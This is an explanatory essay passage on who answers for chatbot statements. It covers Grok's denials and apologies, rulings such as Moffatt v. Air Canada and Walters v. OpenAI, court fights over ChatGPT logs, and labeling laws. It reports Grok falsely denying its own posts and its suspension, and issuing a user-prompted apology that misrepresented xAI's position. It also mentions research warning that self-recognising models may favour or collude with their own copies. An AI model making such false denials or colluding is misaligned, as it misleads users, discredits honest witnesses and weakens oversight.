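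Grok often argued that it could not have written the posts because it was designed to be respectful. Open models in laboratory tests similarly judge authorship by whether a text suits the assistant character. X had also deleted the posts, so Grok could no longer find them there, which probably explains most of its other denials. Neither explanation requires anyone to have told Grok to lie. The denials still misled readers who trusted them, and some would have concluded that honest witnesses had forged their screenshots.

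xAI gave its own account at the end of that week. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company apologized and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI's staff found the harmful lines by experiment, running Grok with different parts of its instructions removed. The company has an interest in how people understand the failure, so its account also needs checking. But it had access to the system's code and instructions, and it published the new instructions so that outsiders could read them.

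xAI posted this statement from Grok's account, which also carries the chatbot's automatic replies. A reader who sees "we deeply apologize" there cannot tell from the account name whether staff or the model wrote it.

Grok was no better at explaining X's brief suspension of its account in August 2025. It told one user that it "was never suspended" and that the screenshot was fake, NDTV (2025) reported. *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports that it told others X had suspended it for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide. Musk posted a screenshot of the suspension notice and wrote that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok did not know why it had happened, according to The Hans India's *Grok AI's X Suspension Sparks Theories*. X gave no formal explanation.

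A chatbot's apology can mislead readers about its company's position. Around the turn of 2026, news outlets quoted Grok's apology for generating a sexualized image of two young girls, which also said that xAI was reviewing the matter. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that a user had prompted Grok to write the apology, and found no official acknowledgment from xAI, X or Musk. The official response, days later, was nearly the opposite of Grok's apology. According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), X's safety team blamed the users who had requested such images and did not apologize for how Grok worked.

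### Who is responsible for a chatbot's statements

The most widely cited ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after his grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that he could buy a regular ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada did not allow such applications and refused the refund. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, gives the damages as 650.88 Canadian dollars.

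To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been negligent, that he had reasonably relied on the statement, and that he had lost money as a result. The airline argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada also argued that it was not responsible for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot simply part of the website.

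Moffatt could show what the chatbot had told him without asking the chatbot to confirm it. He had kept a screenshot, and the airline had admitted in correspondence that the chatbot used "misleading words", according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. The dispute would have been harder to settle if Air Canada had called the screenshot a forgery, and the airline would have needed its own transcript to prove it. A company that keeps no transcripts of its chatbot's conversations may therefore have little evidence against a false accusation.

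The decision is a limited precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) also notes that the decision gives little explanation of why the airline was negligent. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A company that could show careful training and testing might argue that a wrong answer was not negligent, or rely on terms of service that warn of errors.

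The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result in 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court held a medical practice liable for misleading statements that its website's chatbot had made to consumers, and rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper sees this ruling and the one in Moffatt's case as early signs that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other content on a company's website.

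Companies that offer their own AI systems to the public have had mixed results in court. In June 2026, another German court held Google liable for AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, and Google left them uncorrected after a cease-and-desist letter (Tech Newsday, *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*, 2026). Google argued that users know AI output can be wrong, but the court replied that the summaries are "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (quoted in Schneier and Sanders, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026).

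An American court accepted a similar argument about warnings a year earlier. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary containing an invented accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters. Walters sued for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) describes three independent reasons for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. OpenAI also was not at fault to the degree defamation requires, and Walters could not recover damages.

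The court cleared OpenAI without holding ChatGPT responsible for the accusation. It considered what OpenAI had done and what a reader would have understood. Responsibility for a statement therefore depends on both whose statement it legally is and whether that party broke a duty by making it. Air Canada lost on both questions, while OpenAI won on the second. The outcome may also depend on whether the audience believes the chatbot. Riehl did not believe the story, while Moffatt trusted the chatbot and bought a ticket. American courts have more such cases to decide, including one listed by the law firm Benesch in which the activist Robby Starbuck says that Google's chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault.

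Some legislatures have barred the separate-entity defense. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault, which leaves room for disputes between companies. A shop that runs its chatbot on another company's model may have to compensate a customer and then try to recover the money from its supplier under their contract.

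### Chat logs in court

Screenshots are enough when both sides agree about what the chatbot wrote. When they don't, courts can order the parties to produce records. American rules of evidence require only enough proof for a reasonable person to find that a record is what the side presenting it says it is. A qualified person can certify how a computer system produced the record, or use matching hashes to show that a copy is exact. The other side can still challenge the record, and a jury may decide not to believe it.

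The largest fight over chatbot records began with a copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The newspaper showed examples in which OpenAI's models had reproduced its articles nearly word for word. OpenAI objected that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts to get them, and accused it of hiring someone to "hack" its products. The examples alone could not show how often ordinary users received such text, so the newspaper and other publishers wanted users' conversations.

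Many of those conversations were disappearing because OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats, which would make the surviving records misleading. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered most consumer accounts, even when users had chosen to delete their chats. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or developers with zero data retention, whose outputs OpenAI did not store.

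OpenAI fought the order, arguing that it breached the company's promises to users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June, and the duty to preserve new chats ended that September. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case, and proposed searching them itself and producing only the relevant ones. Stein rejected its objections in January 2026.

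If ChatGPT reproduced a publisher's article in one conversation out of a million, a sample of that size should contain about 20 examples, along with the prompts that led to them. Those prompts could help settle whether the Times had to trick the models into reproducing its articles. Removing users' identities does little to weaken this evidence, because the publishers need to know what ChatGPT wrote and how often, not to whom. But a customer trying to prove what a chatbot told her would need the identifying details that the court had OpenAI remove.

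Individual conversations raise a different problem, which is who controls the full transcript. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, quoting ChatGPT conversations they had found on his phone. OpenAI answered that the quotations were selective and filed fuller transcripts with the court under seal, which protected the boy's privacy but kept the public from judging the missing context. In another case that year, the estate of a woman killed by her son complained that OpenAI would not give it his complete chat history. A company can hold the best evidence for or against itself, and the other side may see it only if a judge orders disclosure.

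The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation creates the same tension. It requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary and gives people a right to have it erased. It makes an exception for data needed to bring or defend a legal claim, but a company can seldom know which chats will lead to one. A customer who expects a dispute is better off saving the conversation immediately than relying on the company's copy.

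### What the law requires companies to mark and keep

The laws that now require labels on AI output mostly help people tell whether a machine produced something. They are much less useful to a customer who needs to prove what a particular chatbot told her.

| Law | Covers a chatbot's text? | Required mark | Related duty to keep records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Machine-readable, detectable as AI-generated | At least six months of logs, but only for high-risk systems |
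| China's labeling measures | Yes | Visible notice, plus hidden data in files | At least six months, when a user receives text without the visible notice |
| California AI Transparency Act | No, only images, video and audio | Hidden data, plus an optional visible label | None for chats |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied, so a grammar checker would usually be exempt, but a chatbot that drafts a whole letter would not.

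A separate legal rule requires those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that it is AI-generated. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it, however much of it came from a model.

Companies can use the voluntary code of practice on marking to show that they comply with the Act. The code's first draft, published in December 2025, proposed combining methods such as signed metadata and invisible watermarks because none was sufficient alone, with provider logs as a possible supplement. The Act does not prescribe a particular watermark and requires only that others can detect the text as artificial, so a mark can satisfy the law without identifying the model version, the customer or the date.

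The Act's record-keeping rules, which seem more useful for disputes, rarely apply to ordinary chatbots such as an airline's customer-service bot. They cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess students' exams. The provider of such a system and the organization using it must each keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone systems. Even then, the logs must record events that help people monitor the system and trace risks, but not necessarily the full text of every reply.

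China's measures, in force since September 1, 2025, go further. A service that generates text must add a visible notice, for example at the beginning or end. When users export the text as a file, its metadata must include details such as the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Text copied out of the file loses those details. A user may ask for text without the visible notice, but the provider must then tell the user that they must label it, and keep a record for at least six months of who received it. This rule comes closest to a law on authorship records, though it is designed to trace people who spread unmarked content, not to help customers hold the provider responsible for what its chatbot said.

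California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden data in AI-generated images, video and audio that identifies the provider, the system and its version, and includes the time of creation and a unique identifier. It applies to systems that meet the state's definition of AI and have more than a million monthly users. Lawmakers postponed its start from January to August 2, 2026. The act doesn't cover text, although similar details attached to a chatbot's reply would answer many of the questions in this field.

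Europe's new Product Liability Directive may do more to encourage companies to keep good records. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and EU countries must apply it to products sold after December 9, 2026. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. The directive covers injuries, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help someone who only overpaid for a flight.

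### Whether accountability needs self-recognition

Bai and colleagues argue that a system must recognize its outputs before it can own them, and must own its successes and mistakes before others can hold it accountable. In their words, models "cannot be held responsible for outputs they do not recognize as their own". They found that most models do badly on their self-recognition tests, and they see this as a threat to trust between people and AI.

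The argument relies on a comparison with human relationships, where people expect others to own up to mistakes. But human institutions don't make responsibility depend on recognition. A driver who remembers nothing of an accident can still be liable for it. A company must honor a contract that a former employee signed even if nobody there remembers it, because the signature and the company's files are sufficient evidence. In the cases above, Air Canada had to pay although its chatbot never recognized the statement as its own. The Texas students came under suspicion because ChatGPT readily claimed to have written their work.

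Recognizing its own outputs would not be enough to make a chatbot accountable either. Someone who is accountable for a mistake can usually be made to explain it, correct it or pay for it. Grok's apology for the sexualized image accepted full blame, but it did not commit xAI to anything, and Grok had no money to pay and could not change its own safeguards. Such an apology may even weaken accountability if it satisfies people who would otherwise have pressed the company for an answer. Air Canada would have benefited in a similar way if the tribunal had treated its chatbot as responsible for itself.

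Bai and colleagues could reply that very few errors reach court, and that most users want a chatbot to answer honestly when they ask about a mistake. This is the stronger part of their case, because a model that denies a real statement can make a truthful user look dishonest, as Grok's denials did, and an AI agent that disowns its work may leave someone else to repair it. But answering honestly depends more on access to the conversation or activity log than on an ability to recognize style. Without a record, the honest answer is usually the one Grok gave CNBC, that it could not confirm or deny the post.

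Self-recognition might still help where no records exist, for instance when an open-weight model has run on a private computer. An investigator could treat the model's answer as a lead if tests had established its error rates on similar texts. The answer could not identify who ran the model, though, and that person may be the one responsible for the text. Bai and colleagues call self-recognition a double-edged sword, since a model that recognizes its own work may favor it when grading or collude with copies of itself. Signed replies and well-kept logs would give users a better basis for holding companies to account, without giving models an ability that carries those risks.
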